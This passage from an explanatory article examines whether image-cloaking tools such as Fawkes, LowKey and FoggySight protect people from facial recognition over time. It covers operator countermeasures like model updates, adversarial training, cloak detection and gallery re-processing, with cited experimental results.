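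*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest between defender and operator as a game played in rounds. In each round the defender posts new cloaked pictures, and the operator adds them to everything it collected before. The defender may later switch to a better tool, but this doesn't change the pictures the operator already has. The operator only has to find one method that can learn from the old pictures despite the cloaking. It can then ignore all the later ones, because faces change slowly. The paper cites evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

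There is also reason to expect such a method exists. Friends must still be able to recognise the person in a cloaked photograph, so the identifying information is still in the picture, and a later model may learn to use it.

### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all of that person's gallery pictures at the tool's strongest setting, then searched with uncloaked pictures of the same person. On an older model called WebFace, the cloaks caused errors in 55% to 77% of searches, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The results on other models were less consistent.

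| Tool and release date | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3, July 2020 | WebFace, its own surrogate | Every other model tested |
| Fawkes 1.0, April 2021 | Celeb1M, its own surrogate (100% errors), and several older models | MagFace and an adapted CLIP |
| LowKey, January 2021 | All the conventional face models, including MagFace | An adapted CLIP |

CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, which the researchers trained further on faces.

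Exact weights may be of little use once an operator updates its model, as the Fawkes 1.0 result shows. The tool's makers had the weights of Celeb1M, and their cloak defeated that model every time. The cloak was ineffective against MagFace, which its developers trained on the same photographs by a different method. An operator that switched from Celeb1M to MagFace would have removed almost all of the protection, even without knowing that Fawkes existed.

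These tests are weaker evidence that protection fails as newer models appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the failures show that protection transfers poorly to an unfamiliar model, which need not be a later one. Fawkes 0.3 came before MagFace, but it also failed against models that already existed.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied the effect of time more directly, using object recognition. They altered pictures to fool four models available in 2015, then tested the pictures on models from later years. The table shows some of their results.

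| Model | Date | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The alterations lost much of their effect within five years, but the decline was not steady, and the 2019 model did worse against them than the 2018 one. An operator that waits will probably benefit, though not every update will help.

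The work on CLIP also shows that making a model more accurate can make it less resistant to cloaks. Training on faces raised CLIP's accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. Averaging the new weights with the original ones restored much of it. The resulting model made errors in 16% of searches for LowKey users and was 92% accurate on clean pictures.

An operator can avoid that loss of accuracy by searching with its most accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the best match is weak. In the researchers' test, fewer than 2% of clean pictures went through both models, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

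### Training on the tool's own output

The operator of a face recognition model can adapt it to a particular cloaking tool. The operator uses the tool to cloak photographs of other people, then trains the model to give the clean and cloaked versions similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with pictures of 265 celebrities. When they tested the model on people outside that group, those who had cloaked their photographs were no better protected than those who hadn't.

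Ben Zhao, who helped make Fawkes, argued in the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt a company's model, because the company could not tell which pictures users had cloaked. A company has this problem if it trains on whatever it finds online, but not if it starts with clean photographs and cloaks them itself.

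The operator can also train software to detect cloaks. When tested on people it had not seen before, the researchers' detector found 99.8% of cloaked pictures and raised few false alarms. A detector trained only on Fawkes also found 99.8% of LowKey's pictures, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes's. A new tool might therefore escape detection for a while. A tool could also add secret randomness for each user, so that training on one person's cloaks would not help against another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem, and the randomness would not stop an operator that waits.

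Something similar may have happened to Fawkes in practice. The first version protected users in every test that Shan and colleagues ran on commercial services. Co-author Emily Wenger later said, according to NDTV, that Microsoft's Azure service "suddenly somehow became robust" and that the team did not know why. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* reports that in early 2021 the researchers found evidence that Azure had trained against Fawkes, and that they updated the tool.

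Wenger called the contest between cloaking tools and face recognition a cat-and-mouse arms race. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues disagree, because an update protects only the pictures that people cloak afterwards. The researchers cloaked half of a person's pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, then searched for the person with the Celeb1M face recognition model. The model's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when Fawkes 1.0 had cloaked every picture, because it could still match many of the pictures with older cloaks.

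*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) countered Fawkes in another way, by training models to associate a person with many of the disguises Fawkes might produce, and then cloaking each new photograph before searching. On four models, this raised recognition of Fawkes users from between 11% and 21% to between 71% and 88%. But the method also used 50 clean photographs of the person, and an operator that has those could put them in its gallery instead. *Oriole* is therefore better evidence that an operator can predict Fawkes's output than that an operator would need this method.

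More general cleaning methods work without knowledge of the tool. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how an image generator can remove the faint perturbation by adding noise to a picture and then removing that noise. Some newer tools resist cleaning much better. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional models of faces, tested 49 kinds of processing, including compression, noise removal and face restoration. The less visible of its two versions let through 4.8% of matches on average and 15% under the strongest cleaning. But these treatments are general-purpose, and an operator that trains on the tool's own output is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues write that protection claims fail most often against operators who know about the tool, yet most tools have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents.

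### Fitting one model too closely

Exact knowledge of today's model can even make a cloak less durable. In the earlier linear example, a photograph starts with a similarity score of 0.75, and the best perturbation for the operator's model lowers it by 0.50. Suppose every good face model's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with a shared direction, and the rest of each gradient is specific to that model. The gradients of two models then have a cosine of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

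A defender who has the weights can follow the gradient of today's model exactly, while one who doesn't can approximate the common direction by averaging over many public models. The table also includes an equal mix of the two directions, scaled to the same total size.

| Direction of the perturbation | Score on today's model | Score on its successor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's exact gradient | 0.25 | 0.43 |
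| The common direction | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| An equal mix | 0.28 | 0.37 |

If the match threshold is 0.40, the exact cloak works better than the others today but is the only one that fails after the update. Having the weights does no harm, since the defender can use them in the mix, but it is a mistake to optimise for one model alone just because the test results look so good.

No published experiment appears to have tested the same cloaked photographs against successive versions of one operator's model, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. *Protego* (2025), one of several recent studies that come close, describes a tool that learns a protective pattern from a few pictures of its user, and reports strong results on recognition models not used to compute the pattern. But those models already existed, so the results don't guarantee protection against later ones.

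*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) tested photographs cloaked with Fawkes at medium strength. The researchers computed embeddings of the cloaked photographs with another model and generated faces from them. Many of these faces still passed as the original people on a third model, so the embeddings still contained a good deal of identifying information. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) argues that small perturbations cannot reliably protect a face, and proposes synthesising the protected picture instead.

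### Operators that don't re-process old pictures

A new model can defeat the cloak on an old photograph only if the operator runs that photograph through it. Engineers call this backfilling, and *FastFill* (2023) reports that in many real systems the cost of backfilling prevents updates even when a better model is available.

*Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows how to train new face models whose embeddings can be compared directly with the old ones, so an operator can keep using the old gallery without recomputing its embeddings. This could help defenders, because the stored embedding of a cloaked picture would still come from the model that the cloak was designed to mislead. The new model should place a clean picture of the person near their old clean embeddings, and therefore away from the cloaked one. The study did not test cloaks,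 but in such a system the weights that matter are those in use when the photograph entered the gallery.

Large commercial services also let old models stay in use. When Amazon upgraded its face recognition service, it announced that existing collections would keep using the previous model (AWS, 2018). An answer in the support thread *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes* says moving pictures to a newer version is optional. Microsoft's *Face API* documentation says face lists from before March 2019 remain on the first model, and the service can't convert their stored embeddings to another version. The British police database mentioned earlier was also running outdated software.

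Some operators can't re-process their galleries. According to AWS, Amazon's collections store embeddings but not images, so a customer who has deleted the photographs has nothing to run through the new model. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) gives surveillance pictures as an example of images that a system may be unable to keep for privacy reasons.

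None of this offers much reassurance to people whose photographs are held by a company that copies pictures from the internet and keeps them. If one processor could embed 1,000 faces a second (an invented speed), 100 of them would take about three and a half days to embed 30 billion pictures, the size attributed to Clearview's gallery in 2023. The company could also do the work gradually while the old gallery stays in service, as *FastFill* describes. Vendors provide software for this. NtechLab's *Migrate to Different Detector or Model* explains how to regenerate stored embeddings, and Innovatrics' *Biometric templates migration* says that the vast majority of old entries should convert from saved face crops.

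An operator looking for one named person can run that person's pictures through the new model in seconds, without re-processing the whole gallery, and compare them with a new photograph. Wenger and colleagues note that most protective tools assume the operator is not making this kind of special effort.

### Adding new decoys

In *FoggySight*, other people upload decoys to crowd a person out of search results. This has an advantage over individual cloaking because helpers can upload new decoys after the operator changes its model.

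Evtimov and colleagues tested the scheme on 19 people with 50 photographs each. When they had access to the model and aimed decoys at randomly chosen pictures of the protected person, that person was the closest match in only about 20% of searches. Without access, they reduced correct identification by Microsoft's Azure service to below 10%, but they needed 36 decoys for every clean picture and a perturbation limit more than 12 times as high. Someone with 50 clean pictures in the gallery would need 100 to 200 decoys if the helpers had the model, and 1,800 if they didn't. The helpers might have to supply that many again after each update, so continuing access to the operator's models would save a lot of work.

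Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the operator could ignore the decoys by searching only photographs posted before the first tools for making them appeared. This would work against most adults who were already online in 2020, but not against someone whose first public photograph came later. In that case, the operator could still try to detect the decoys.

Evtimov and colleagues doubted that operators would adopt models that resist altered pictures, because resistance usually reduces accuracy. The two-model system described above weakens that argument. Evtimov and colleagues also warned that their own scheme is unsuitable for people who must not be found. In the random-target tests, a list of the 100 closest entries always included at least one genuine picture of the protected person. The scheme makes such a list harder to interpret, which may be enough for someone who only wants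 plausible deniability.

### In front of a live camera

When the defender alters a face before a camera records it, the operator has already chosen its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this order favours the defender, and they exclude such cases from their argument.

The advantage lasts only if the operator uses the picture once, because the defender can't change a picture after it is stored. Wenger and colleagues call this one-time protection and warn that operators sometimes add query pictures to their galleries. US border authorities, for example, say that they store photographs of arriving foreign travellers as reference images in a larger government database. Operators may also keep footage from a street camera and search it later with a better model.

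### A holiday photograph and a walk past a camera

Suppose a person knows the exact model, detector and threshold that one company uses. They cloak a holiday photograph, confirm that it avoids a match and post it publicly. Five companies copy it, and the cloak works against all of their current models. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each company independently has a 20% chance per year of re-processing the picture with a model that defeats the cloak. The cloak then has a 33% chance of surviving five years at a given company, but only a 0.4% chance of surviving at all five. Even if one company never updates its model, another that holds the same picture could still identify the person.

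The same person walks past a shop camera wearing a pattern computed for its model, which they also know. If the system compares each face immediately and deletes the picture, the pattern has to work for only a few seconds. If the shop keeps its footage for 30 days, the same invented rate gives about a 2% chance that a better model exposes the person during that time. If the shop keeps the footage for ever, the long-term risk is much the same as for the holiday photograph.

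The worn pattern may still fail, because it has to work under the shop's lighting and from the camera's angle, while a photograph is easy to alter precisely and test before posting. The face paint described earlier mostly failed even against the model used to compute it. But if the person learns that the shop has changed its model, they can compute a new pattern before walking past again, whereas they can't update the copies of the holiday photograph.
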